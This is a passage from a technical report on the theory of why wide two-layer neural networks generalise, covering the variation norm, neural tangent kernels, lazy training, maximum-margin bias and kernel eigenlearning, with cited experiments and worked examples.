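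Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks do better simply because they can represent the true labelling better. They trained a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) on all the images, including the test images, and then replaced every label with that network's prediction. Because 4 or 16 units can represent the new labels exactly, additional units cannot improve the representation. With 2,000 training images, test error still fell as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero. Changing 5% of the labels at random caused no significant overfitting either. On the original labels, weight decay lowered test error slightly but did not change the trend.

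They suspected that training was somehow keeping the weights small, and that the size of the weights, rather than the number of units, limits capacity. Their model for this was matrix factorisation, which is equivalent to a network with linear hidden units. In that model, limiting the number of hidden units limits the rank of the product matrix. Penalising the squared entries of both factors instead limits the sum of the product's singular values, which works well in practice with any number of hidden units. So they asked what weight decay does to a ReLU network of unlimited width.

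### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Write the network without the factor 1/√m, as f(x) = Σ_j a_j max(w_j·x + b_j, 0), and add λ times the penalty

½ Σ_j (a_j² + ‖w_j‖²)

to the training error. The offsets b_j carry no penalty. Now multiply w_j and b_j by a positive number c and divide a_j by c. The ReLU's output grows by the factor c, the output weight shrinks by the same factor, and the function f stays the same. The penalty does change. With one input, a = 8 and w = 2, the unit costs ½(64 + 4) = 34. With c = 2 it becomes a = 4 and w = 4, and costs 16. No other c does better, because

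½(a² + ‖w‖²) − |a|‖w‖ = ½(|a| − ‖w‖)² ≥ 0,

and the product |a|‖w‖ is the same for every c. At any minimum of the objective, then, each unit has |a_j| = ‖w_j‖ and costs |a_j|‖w_j‖. If we describe the same function with input weights rescaled to length 1, the total cost is

Σ_j |a_j|.

Squared penalties on both layers therefore act as an absolute-value penalty (ℓ1) on the output weights of units of fixed size.

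The kernel case differs because its squared penalty, on the output weights alone, favours spreading weight over many similar units. With a hundred nearly identical units, a weight of 1 on one of them gives a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.01 on each gives a total penalty of 0.01. The fit with the smallest penalty therefore spreads its weight over as many units as possible, and in the infinite-width limit it depends only on averages over the random units, that is, on the kernel. Under the absolute-value penalty, both options give a penalty of 1, so a fit can use one well-chosen unit without increasing the penalty.

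Rosset and others showed that some minimiser of the ℓ1 problem uses at most n + 1 units, even when every possible unit is available. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that, for a network with one output and more than n hidden units, weight decay has the same minimum as for an infinitely wide network. Training may not find weights that reach this minimum.

### The variation norm

The variation norm of a function f is the smallest value of Σ_j |a_j| over all ways of writing f with ReLU units whose input weights have length 1, including limits of ever wider networks. We can write both this norm and the RKHS norm in terms of the function c(w, b) from the previous calculations, which assigns an output weight to every possible hidden unit. Among all c that produce f, the RKHS norm is the smallest root-mean-square of c, and the variation norm is the smallest average of |c|. The average of |c| never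 exceeds the root-mean-square of c, so every function in the RKHS also has a finite variation norm.

Bach (2014) points out in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* that the converse fails even for a single hidden unit. A ReLU unit with input weights of length 1 has variation norm 1, but its RKHS norm is infinite, as it was for step units.

For one input there is an exact formula. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that the variation norm, with a free constant added to the output, is

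max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

Two bounds show why the norm can't be smaller. With w = ±1, each unit has a single kink, where the slope of f changes by a_j, so the total change of slope is at most Σ|a_j|. Only the right-facing units are on far to the right, and only the left-facing ones far to the left, so the sum of the two end slopes is also at most Σ|a_j|. Savarese and colleagues showed that the larger of the two bounds can always be reached.

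With the random-feature kernel, the penalty is 2∫ f″² plus end terms instead of ∫ |f″|. If a ReLU's kink is smoothed over an interval of length h, f″ equals 1/h there. Then ∫ |f″| is 1 for every h, while 2∫ f″² is 2/h, or 200 for h = 0.01. For an exact kink, ∫ |f″| is still 1 but 2∫ f″² is infinite.

The formula also shows that the variation norm is not the RKHS norm of any kernel. An RKHS norm comes from an inner product, so it satisfies ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². The variation norm violates this identity for f = max(x, 0) and g = max(x − 1, 0). Both functions have variation norm 1, so the right side is 4. Their sum and difference each have two kinks of size 1, though in the difference one is up and one is down. Both therefore have norm 2, and the left side is 8.

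The fitted curves differ as well. With the ReLU kernel the fit is a smooth cubic spline, and there is exactly one. Savarese and colleagues proved that under the variation norm, joining neighbouring training points by straight lines is always an optimal exact fit, with suitable slopes at the two ends, but usually not the only one. In the earlier example with labels −1 at x = −0.5 and 1 at x = 0.5, one unit is enough:

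−1 + 2 max(x + 0.5, 0), or 1 − 2 max(0.5 − x, 0).

Both have norm 2, and so does any weighted average of them. At x = 1 the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 1, so every prediction from 1 to 2 is equally good under the penalty. The kernel's prediction was 1.75. The straight line 2x has norm 4, because its end slopes add up to 4. Savarese and colleagues saw the same ambiguity in training when they fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units and a tiny penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible norm, 4.35, but their curves were visibly different.

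The formula is harder to interpret when f has d inputs instead of one. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets: The Multivariate Case* (Ongie et al., 2019), it applies the Laplacian (the sum of second derivatives) (d + 1)/2 times to f, integrates the result over every hyperplane, and takes the total absolute value of these integrals. Each ReLU unit has its kink along a hyperplane, so a function that bends only across a few hyperplanes can have a small norm in any dimension.

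### Targets that depend on a few directions

Bach worked out how this affects test error. Suppose the target is g(v·x), so it depends on the input only through the direction v. A network with trained input weights can point all its units along v, so the target's variation norm is the same as that of g on a line, for any input dimension d. This structure does not reduce the RKHS norm, because the kernel treats all directions alike.

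The table gives Bach's bounds on the excess test loss for ReLU units and a loss with bounded slope, without constants or logarithms.

| Target | Variation norm | RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | √d · n^(−1/2) | d · n^(−1/2) |
| Sum of k ReLU units | k√d · n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Sum of k Lipschitz functions, each of one direction | k√d · n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Lipschitz function of s directions | √d · n^(−1/(s+3)) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |
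| Any Lipschitz function | n^(−1/(d+3)) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |

With ten inputs and a target that depends on two unknown directions, halving the bound takes 32 times as many examples under the variation norm and 8,192 times as many under the RKHS norm. For a target without such structure, both norms give equally slow rates. Apart from the choice of norm limit, the same estimator achieves every rate in the middle column, so you don't need to know in advance which row applies.

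If the target depends on only a few of the input coordinates, we can also penalise the absolute values of the input weights. The bound then depends on the number of inputs d only through log d, and Bach notes that d may be far larger than the number of examples.

### The missing algorithm

These guarantees apply to the function that minimises the training error within a limit on the variation norm. Finding it is a convex optimisation problem over functions. Bach describes a standard method that builds the network one unit at a time. Each step finds the hidden unit whose outputs correlate best with the current errors on the training examples and mixes it into the network. After t steps, the training objective is within order 1/t of its minimum.

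Finding the unit is the hard part. For step units, it means finding the hyperplane that separates two classes with the fewest mistakes, which is NP-hard even to approximate within a constant factor. The ReLU case is also NP-hard. Bach tried replacing the search with easier convex problems, but none was accurate enough to preserve the bounds. He left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could preserve them.

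Random features do not remove this difficulty. Drawing many random units and fitting their output weights with an absolute-value penalty converges to the right answer as the number of units grows. But Bach points out that this generally takes a number of units exponential in d, because useful directions are so rare among random ones. The kernel space avoids the difficulty because its fit is the solution of a linear system.

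Neyshabur and colleagues had raised a related objection to explaining generalisation in terms of small networks. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn every labelling that comes from a small network, even when it is allowed to fit a larger one. Both results are about the worst case, so they don't rule out gradient descent succeeding on the data people have in practice. Whether gradient descent tends to find solutions of small variation norm is a separate question.

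### Error estimates from the norm of the target

E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee that compares the trained network with kernel ridge regression. Their penalty is the path norm, Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖₁. Each term is the product from the rescaling argument, but with the length of w_j measured by ‖w_j‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the input weights.

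E and colleagues define the size of a target f* as the smallest root-mean-square output weight needed to represent it, minimised over both the distribution of hidden units and their weights. This equals the variation norm. Suppose f* is a network whose output weights a_j have absolute values that sum to A. If we draw unit j with probability |a_j|/A and give it an output weight of A or −A, matching the sign of a_j, the average output is f* and the root-mean-square weight is A. So the variation norm is the smallest RKHS norm that f* has under any random-feature kernel. They call the set of functions with finite variation norm Barron space, and describe it as the union of the RKHSs of all these kernels. Training both layers with the ℓ2 penalty is then like kernel ridge regression with a kernel that depends partly on the labels.

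For the network that minimises the penalised objective, they bound the test error by order

‖f*‖²/m + ‖f*‖ √(log d/n),

apart from further logarithms, where ‖f*‖ is the variation norm. The bound for random features from before has the same shape with the RKHS norm in place of the variation norm. Extra width again does no harm, and label noise adds only logarithmic factors.

Their example target is a single ReLU unit, which has variation norm 1 and infinite RKHS norm. They measured how quickly test error fell as n grew, expressing the rate as a power n^(−β).

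| Inputs d | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β, trained network | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| β, kernel ridge regression | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

At d = 1,000, halving the error requires multiplying the number of examples by about 2 for the network and about 140 for the kernel. The target is the most favourable possible for the network. Still, gradient-based training evidently found good solutions here, despite the hardness results.

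Results on real images support the theory less well. E and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on two-class versions of MNIST (digits 0–4 against 5–9) and CIFAR-10 (two of the ten classes), with and without the path-norm penalty. The last two columns give the path norm divided by √n, which is the main part of their bound on the gap between training and test error.

| Data and training examples | Test accuracy, no penalty | Test accuracy, penalty | Norm/√n, no penalty | Norm/√n, penalty |
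|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 84.5% | 86.9% | 58 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 70.5% | 72.0% | 507 | 0.43 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 98.8% | 97.8% | 58 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, 100 | 78.7% | 74.9% | 162 | 0.41 |

The penalty shrank the norm by a factor of several hundred and moved the accuracy by a few points, up on CIFAR-10 and down on MNIST. Without the penalty, the norm also grew with width. A small path norm therefore can't explain why the unpenalised networks predicted well, at least not through this bound, and these runs don't support the idea that training keeps the norm small without a penalty. Even with the penalty, the bound is loose, because its constant for 784 pixels is about 15, which turns 0.27 into 4, while the loss used never exceeds 0.5.

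Noisy labels would make any exact fit look even worse. With 100 equally spaced inputs on [−1, 1] and label noise of standard deviation 0.1, as in the earlier step-kernel example, the slope between neighbouring points changes so much that every exact fit has ∫ |f″| of at least about 950, however smooth the true function is. Replacing the RKHS norm with the variation norm explains which targets a trained network can learn from few examples, but not why interpolating noise can be harmless.

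### Learning the projections inside a kernel

If the variation norm amounts to choosing the best kernel, we could also choose the kernel explicitly and solve the rest exactly. Follain and Bach (2025) do this in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation*. Their model is

f(x) = c + (1/m) Σ_j g_j(w_j·x),

where the w_j are directions to be learned and each g_j is a whole function of one variable with g_j(0) = 0. The penalty is the average of ‖g_j‖, where ‖g‖² = ∫ g′². Because the norms are not squared, the penalty can switch off a useless direction entirely, as the absolute value does for a ReLU unit.

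The functions g_j never need to be stored. Follain and Bach use

‖g‖ = min over β > 0 of ½(‖g‖²/β + β),

the same inequality as in the rescaling of a ReLU unit. For fixed β the penalty on g is a square, so the problem is kernel ridge regression. The kernel on a line that belongs to ∫ g′² is the Brownian kernel, k_B(s, t) = min(|s|, |t|) if s and t have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Doubling both arguments doubles it, so each β can disappear into the length of its w_j. What remains is kernel ridge regression with the kernel

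k(x, y) = (1/m) Σ_j k_B(w_j·x, w_j·y)

plus a penalty on the average length of the w_j. The algorithm alternates between solving for the kernel coefficients exactly and taking one gradient step on the directions. Each round solves an n by n system, so it has the usual n³ cost of kernel methods.

If the target belongs to their function space, they prove that the excess test loss is at most of order

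min( √(d/n), n^(−1/6) ),

up to logarithms, for inputs of bounded size. The second rate doesn't depend on d, but it is slow, since halving it takes 64 times as many examples. They conjecture that n^(−1/2) without d is the truth. The theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the global minimum, and they have no proof that it does. They do argue that the doubling property helps, and tested this by swapping in Gaussian and exponential kernels, which lack it. With 45 inputs, 5 relevant directions and 214 training examples, all three versions fitted the training data very well, but the Brownian one had much lower test error.

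In another simulation, the target depended on 3 directions out of 15, and both their model and an ordinary ReLU network had 50 hidden units. Both reached high test scores as the sample grew towards 500, though their model needed fewer examples. Ridge regression with a fixed Brownian kernel improved much more slowly. Their model also recovered the three directions. The ReLU network did not recover them at any sample size, even when it predicted well. With the sample fixed at 212 and the number of input variables rising to 50, all three methods got worse, the fixed kernel fastest.

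The comparison is closer on real data. Follain and Bach compared the methods on about twenty tabular regression problems with 3 to 256 inputs, using 400 training examples for most of them. Their model and the ReLU network did about equally well on average, and the fixed kernel was often the worst method, so learning the directions mattered more than how the two methods learned them. The best version of their model used a different penalty, not covered by their theorem, that pushes the directions towards a low-dimensional subspace.

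## 2018 to 2019: gradient descent on very wide networks gives a second kernel

A penalty on both layers leads to the variation norm, but many networks generalise well without a penalty. In that case, the training procedure alone determines which exact fit to the data the network learns. For very wide networks, gradient descent on all the weights can choose the same fit as a kernel method whose kernel differs from the random-feature kernel.

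### Random labels and interpolating kernels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the random-label experiment on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One network had a single hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, with 1.2 million weights for 50,000 training images. It fitted 99.3% of the random labels, and its test accuracy was then 10.6%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels it fitted every training image and reached a test accuracy of 50.5%, or 50.4% with weight decay. A small convolutional network scored 85.8% without weight decay and 86.0% with it.

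The Rademacher complexity of the functions that these networks can reach is therefore near its maximum, so a bound based on it allows any test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that training cannot be confining the networks to a small, simple set of functions fixed in advance, because random labels would then have produced a high training error.

Kernel methods behave in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also fitted CIFAR-10 exactly with a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels. The kernel's test error was 46%, a little lower than the one-hidden-layer network's 49.5%. On MNIST digits the error was 1.2%, and adding a penalty did not improve it. They doubted that a small norm explains such results, because a wavelet transform of the digits halved the error to 0.6% while raising the norm of the fit from about 220 to 390. But the transform also changes the kernel, and norms under different kernels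 are not comparable, so this is weak evidence against using the norm to compare fits with the same kernel.

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, more systematically studied interpolating kernel machines, which fit their training data exactly. They used Gaussian kernels and the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖/s) on six real data sets and two synthetic ones. The exact fits had test errors at or near the lowest seen during training, so stopping early helped little. In one synthetic problem, the class depended on the first of 50 inputs, and a linear boundary separated the two classes almost perfectly. Corrupting 1% of the labels raised the norm of the fit more than tenfold, but the test error stayed at the lowest possible level. With 80% of the MNIST labels corrupted, the interpolating machines still performed well above chance.

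These results are hard to reconcile with norm-based bounds. Belkin and colleagues proved that, when labels are noisy, any function that fits them with a fixed margin has a Gaussian-kernel norm of at least A exp(B n^(1/d)) for some constants A and B. Bounds that depend on a power of the norm must therefore diverge as n grows, but in high dimensions this may happen only at very large n. For d = 50, n^(1/d) rises only from 1.15 to 1.32 between a thousand and a million examples, so the norms Belkin and colleagues measured are better evidence than the theorem.

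They also counted how many passes through the data the kernels needed to fit random labels. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel needed 4 passes for the true labels and 7 for random ones, while the Gaussian kernel needed 20 and 873. Zhang's ReLU networks had taken about three times as long to fit random labels, so they resembled the Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. Belkin and colleagues conjectured that fully connected networks prefer similar functions to kernel machines, but had no theorem linking their kernels to networks trained in full.

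### The tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, supplied a theorem of this kind for networks of any depth. With one hidden layer we can derive their kernel in a few lines. Draw every weight, including the output weights and offsets, independently from a standard normal distribution. Let f₀ be the network at this starting point, Δ the list of changes in all m(d + 2) weights during training, and g(x) the list of slopes of f(x) with respect to each weight at the start. For small changes,

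f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·Δ.

For hidden unit j, the slopes are

- σ(w_j·x + b_j)/√m for the output weight a_j,
- a_j σ′(w_j·x + b_j) x/√m for the input weights w_j,
- a_j σ′(w_j·x + b_j)/√m for the offset b_j.

The approximation is linear in Δ, though not in x, so it is a linear model with features g(x). Its kernel is

g(x)·g(y) = (1/m) Σ_j σ(w_j·x + b_j) σ(w_j·y + b_j) + (x·y + 1)(1/m) Σ_j a_j² σ′(w_j·x + b_j) σ′(w_j·y + b_j).

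Both sums are averages over independent units, and a_j² has mean 1. As m grows, the law of large numbers therefore gives the neural tangent kernel

k_T(x, y) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·y + b)] + (x·y + 1) E[σ′(w·x + b) σ′(w·y + b)].

The first term is the random-feature kernel, which comes from the output weights. The input weights contribute the part with x·y, and the offsets contribute the part with 1.

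For ReLU units, σ′ is the step function, so Cho and Saul's formulas give both expectations. We only need to append a 1 to each input, writing X = (x, 1) and Y = (y, 1), because w·x + b is the inner product of (w, b) with X. If θ is the angle between X and Y, then

k_T(x, y) = ‖X‖ ‖Y‖ (sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ)/(2π).

When x = y, this equals ‖X‖², and the output weights contribute half of it. When X and Y are at right angles, only the output weights contribute.

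For small angles the expression in brackets is about 2π − θ, so the kernel falls linearly from a sharp peak, like the Laplacian and step kernels, whereas the random-feature ReLU kernel has a rounded peak. The extra term is the step kernel times X·Y, so functions of finite norm need only about (d + 1)/2 derivatives, as for random step units, rather than the (d + 3)/2 needed for random ReLU units. Training all the weights of a very wide ReLU network therefore allows rougher functions than training the output weights alone. This may be why ReLU networks and Laplacian kernels fit random labels with similar ease.

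The two kernels also give different predictions. In the earlier example with labels −1 at x = −0.5 and 1 at x = 0.5, the tangent kernel matrix has 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.688 off it. If the network's output starts at zero everywhere, training all the weights gives a prediction of 1.58 at x = 1, while training only the output weights, with the same Gaussian input weights, gives 1.80.

### Why the features stay fixed

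The linear model is useful only if the weights stay close to where they started. To see that they do, take the shortest Δ that fits the data exactly. It is a combination of the training features,

Δ = Σ_i α_i g(x_i), with α = K⁻¹(y − f₀),

where K is the tangent kernel matrix, y the labels and f₀ the starting outputs on the training inputs. Neither K nor α grows with the width, while each entry of g(x_i) is of order 1/√m. Each weight therefore moves by order 1/√m. The output still changes by order 1, because about m small moves, each multiplied by a slope of order 1/√m, add up in a consistent direction:

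m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1.

In the two-point example, ‖Δ‖² is 3.56. With three weights per unit, a weight typically moves by 0.11 in a network of 100 units and by 0.011 in one of 10,000, compared with a starting size of about 1.

Moves of this size also change a unit's features by a fraction of order 1/√m. A ReLU unit's slope jumps when the unit switches on or off at a training input, but only about 1/√m of the units are close enough to the switching point to do so. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel therefore stays the same throughout training, and the linear model becomes exact.

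Jacot and colleagues proved this for squared error over any fixed length of training. Their proof assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU. They did not think this condition was essential, and their experiments used ReLUs. In networks of depth four, the kernel grew visibly during 200 steps of training at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000. The trained networks' functions were already close to the theory at width 50, though on a task with only four training points.

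### Training time and starting point in place of a penalty

When the kernel is fixed, we can solve gradient descent without a penalty exactly in the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the training errors shrink separately along each eigenvector of K/n, and the component with eigenvalue μ is multiplied by exp(−μt) after time t. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found the three largest eigenvalues to be 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. Reducing the error to about a third takes 22 units of time along the first eigenvector and about 930 along the second.

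If we stop at time t, the fit has recovered a fraction 1 − exp(−μt) of each component of the labels. Kernel ridge regression recovers μ/(μ + λ). With λ = 1/t, the two fractions are similar: 0.10 and 0.09 when μt = 0.1, and 0.63 and 0.50 when μt = 1. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) uses this similarity to transfer results between the two methods. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026) points out that the stopping time is the only source of this shrinkage in a model with a fixed kernel and no penalty term.

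If training runs to the end, nothing shrinks, and only a preference among exact fits remains. Every gradient step adds a combination of the vectors g(x_i) to the weights. As with the output weights alone, training therefore ends at the exact fit closest to the starting weights, and the function it finds is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k_T(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀).

Averaged over random starts, f₀ is zero and the prediction is that of kernel ridge regression with a vanishing penalty. A single network's predictions depend on its own f₀, whose effect cancels at the training inputs but not elsewhere, so two networks that differ only in their random start disagree on new inputs. We can avoid this by creating hidden units in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, which makes f₀ zero and leaves the limiting kernel unchanged.

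### Lazy training depends on the output scale

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named the behaviour in which weights stay near their starting values, and attributed it to the scale of the model's output rather than to great width. It can happen with a single weight. Suppose the model's output is α(v² − 1), the target is 1, and v starts at 1, so the output starts at 0. Training ends at v = √(1 + 1/α). For α = 1 that is 1.41, and the slope of the output with respect to v has grown by 41%. For α = 100, v is 1.005 and the slope has grown by 0.5%. When the output is scaled up, a tiny change in the weight is enough to fit the target, and any smooth function is almost linear over a tiny change.

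Their criterion for squared error is that training is lazy when

(distance from the starting output to the labels) × (size of the second derivative)/(size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1. In the example this number is 1/(2α). Multiplying any model's output by α divides the number by α, provided the starting output stays bounded. Large starting weights have the same effect in a ReLU network without offsets, because multiplying all its weights by c multiplies the output by c².

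For a one-hidden-layer network with a factor α(m) in front of the sum over units, they bounded the number by order

1/√m + 1/(m α(m)).

Both terms go to zero as the width grows if α(m) = 1/√m, as in this report's formula for the network. If α(m) = 1/m, the second term is 1 at every width, and the weights have to move.

| | Factor 1/√m | Factor 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Output at a random start | order 1 | order 1/√m |
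| Slope of the output in one weight | order 1/√m | order 1/m |
| Change per weight needed to move the output by 1 | order 1/√m | order 1 |
| Tangent kernel during training | fixed in the limit | changes |

The 1/m version is called the mean-field scaling. Its slopes are smaller, so the gradient steps must be multiplied by m. At infinite width the output is the average of a·σ(w·x + b) over the current distribution of hidden units, and training moves that distribution according to a partial differential equation. The network therefore still learns features in this limit. Whether an infinitely wide network is a kernel method depends on how we scale its output and its gradient steps.

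Chizat and colleagues tested the difference on labels from a network with three ReLU units and 100 inputs. With the 1/√m factor, test loss rose as the trained network got wider, while with 1/m it stayed fairly close to zero. They also fixed the width at 50, trained on 1,000 examples and varied the size of the starting weights. Larger starting weights gave a higher test loss, up to a plateau that matched the linear approximation. A target with three hidden units favours feature learning, so these runs show that lazy training can increase test loss, but not by how much it does so on real data.

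Chizat and colleagues therefore also trained deep convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. A widened VGG-11 had a test accuracy of 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% when a huge output scale made its training lazy. For a ResNet the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. A method with random features and no feature learning had reached 84.2%. But the lazy networks also did badly on their training images, classifying only 61% and 55% of them correctly. A linearised network that other researchers had designed for the purpose reached 77.4%. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training was unlikely to be behind the success of neural networks on hard problems. *Fit without fear* (2021), which argues that understanding kernels is a key to deep learning, still left open whether kernels could fully explain generalisation in networks.

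### Maximum margins in classification

So far the loss has been squared error, which training can reduce to zero. Classifiers usually use the logistic loss, the average of log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) for labels y = ±1. It is positive for any finite weights, and once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its output always lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing, so we have to study the limit of f divided by its norm.

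The margin of f is the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) over the training examples. A maximum-margin function has the largest margin among all functions of norm at most 1. Up to scale, it is also the function of smallest norm that satisfies y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example, so it is the counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolant.

If we train only the output weights, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin function in the RKHS norm of the finite network's kernel. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) proved that, with suitable step sizes, the gap between the achieved margin and the maximum shrinks like 1/√t over t steps. As the width grows, the margin tends to that of the limiting random-feature kernel. They also proved that training both layers leads to the maximum-margin function in the variation norm, under conditions given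 below.

A simplified model shows why the norm changes. Each hidden unit's input weights have a fixed direction, and only the unit's size r_j varies. When we train only the output weights, unit j contributes r_j times a fixed function, and gradient descent increases r_j in proportion to how useful the unit is for the fit. When we train both layers, unit j contributes r_j² times a fixed function. The gradient of r_j² contains a factor r_j, so the contribution grows at a rate proportional to its own size. If two units start equal and have constant usefulness 1 and 0.9, their contributions approach the ratio 1 to 0.9 when we train only the output weights. When we train both layers, the contributions grow like exp(t) and exp(0.9t), and by t = 50 the better unit's is about 150 times as large. Training both layers therefore concentrates weight on a few good units, which an absolute-value penalty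 also favours.

The theorem for both layers, in which the directions move too, needs several conditions:

- The network is infinitely wide, in the mean-field scaling.
- The starting hidden units cover every direction.
- Each unit's contribution is a smooth function that quadruples when its weights double. Squared ReLU units qualify, but for ordinary ReLU units Chizat and Bach have only a partial result, with an assumption that they call arguably too strong.
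- The direction of the network converges. The theorem assumes this and does not prove it.

The theorem also gives no estimate of how long training takes. It is compatible with Bach's finding that the search for the best hidden unit is NP-hard, because training may take impractically long on hard problems. The variation norm grows without limit during training, but training makes the margin large relative to the norm.

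The variation-norm margin is valuable when the classes differ only along a few directions. Suppose the inputs have length at most R and some projection onto r dimensions keeps the two classes at least D apart. Chizat and Bach bounded the test error of the maximum-margin classifier by a term of order (R/D)^((r+3)/2)/√n, slightly simplified. For the RKHS classifier, the same bound holds only with r equal to the input dimension d. With 15 inputs and r = 2, halving D multiplies the bound by about 6 for the variation norm and by 512 for the RKHS norm. They confirmed the advantage in simulations with 1,000 ReLU units, where the class depended on two of the inputs and the others were noise, and training both layers gave a lower test error than training the output layer alone.

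In one run, they trained a network with two inputs from very large starting weights (standard deviation 40), using small steps. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin function of the tangent kernel and then, much later, the one for the variation norm. Under the logistic loss the weights never stop growing, so they eventually leave the neighbourhood in which the linear approximation holds. With squared error the gradient vanishes as the network fits the data, so training can stay lazy to the end.

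### A vanishing penalty outside the kernel regime

In the kernel regime, gradient flow reaches the same exact fit as minimising the loss plus a penalty λ‖Δ‖² on the change Δ from the starting weights, in the limit λ → 0. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, showed that this equivalence fails when the features change during training. They illustrated this with two models, (θ₁ + θ₂)x and θ₁θ₂x, and a single training example, x = 1 with label 1.

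The first model is linear in its weights, and any θ with θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 fits the example. The second is the simplest network with a trained hidden layer, one linear unit with input weight θ₁ and output weight θ₂, and it fits when θ₁θ₂ = 1. For the second model, the rates of change under gradient flow are

dθ₁/dt = 2(1 − θ₁θ₂)θ₂ and dθ₂/dt = 2(1 − θ₁θ₂)θ₁.

Multiplying the first equation by θ₁ and the second by θ₂ gives equal right-hand sides, so θ₁² − θ₂² never changes. It is 0.25 at the start (0.5, 0), and combining this with θ₁θ₂ = 1 gives the end point. The penalised solutions are the points on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 closest to the start or to zero.

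| Training from (0.5, 0) | (θ₁ + θ₂)x | θ₁θ₂x |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, no penalty | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.06, 0.94) |
| Vanishing penalty on the distance from the start | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.15, 0.87) |
| Vanishing penalty on the weights themselves | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.00, 1.00) |

In the linear model the penalty on distance agrees with gradient flow. Ordinary weight decay does not, because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values. In the product model neither penalty agrees with gradient flow. With a tiny penalty, training first brings the weights almost to (1.06, 0.94), where the error is practically zero. After that only the penalty still has an effect, and it slowly moves the weights along the curve of exact fits. This takes a time of order 1/λ, so a smaller penalty slows the movement but does not reduce how far the weights go.

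The same mechanism connects weight decay to the variation norm. For a ReLU unit without an offset, gradient flow without weight decay keeps a_j² − ‖w_j‖² constant, so a unit that starts with |a_j| ≠ ‖w_j‖ stays that way. Any positive amount of weight decay eventually makes the two equal, and the absolute-value penalty follows from that equality.

In the two-weight example, the slide doesn't change predictions, because every point with θ₁θ₂ = 1 gives f(x) = x. In a larger network, different weights can give the same outputs on the training inputs but different outputs elsewhere, so the slide can change the test error. Whittle and colleagues' theorem covers wide networks with smooth activations whose training outputs remain sensitive to the weights near the exact fits. The effect is absent for some special starting points, such as (0.5, 0.5), from which all three methods end at (1, 1).

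They propose penalising the squared length of the path that the weights have travelled during training. The gradient of this penalty points along the path, so it never pushes the weights sideways along the exact fits, and under exact gradient flow the penalty is equivalent to stopping early. They tested it by adapting pretrained networks to two new tasks, predicting people's ages from photographs and review scores from text. Under strong penalties, test error rose sharply for weight decay and for the penalty on distance from the start, but only mildly for the path-length penalty. Under weak penalties with early stopping, all three performed alike. The experiments support the claim that ordinary penalties can damage useful pretrained features. They do not test the vanishing-penalty limit, because early stopping ended the weakly penalised runs before slow drift along the exact fits could matter.

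## From 2019: exact predictions of the kernel's test error

The norm-based bounds are too loose to show how much harm it does to fit noisy labels exactly. For kernel ridge regression, we can instead calculate the test error itself for any given target function, by splitting the target into components that the kernel learns at different rates.

### A conservation law

Over any source of inputs, a kernel has an expansion

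k(x, y) = Σ_i μ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(y).

The eigenfunctions φ_i each have mean square 1 over the inputs, and the product of any two of them averages to zero. The eigenvalues μ_i ≥ 0 are in decreasing order. We can write the target as Σ_i v_i φ_i(x), so component i contributes v_i² to the target's mean square.

Suppose the target is φ_i alone, without noise, and let u_i be the column of its values at the n training inputs. The ridge fit is k(x)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹u_i. Each k(x, x_j) contains the term μ_i φ_i(x_j) φ_i(x), so the fit contains φ_i(x) multiplied by

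L_i = μ_i u_iᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹u_i.

This is the learned fraction of component i, a number between 0 and 1. Since K = Σ_i μ_i u_i u_iᵀ, the learned fractions of all components add up to the trace of K(K + nλI)⁻¹, which is n without a penalty and less than n with one. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, proved this conservation law, which holds for every training set. So no kernel learns every target well, because a kernel with a larger eigenvalue for one component learns less of the others.

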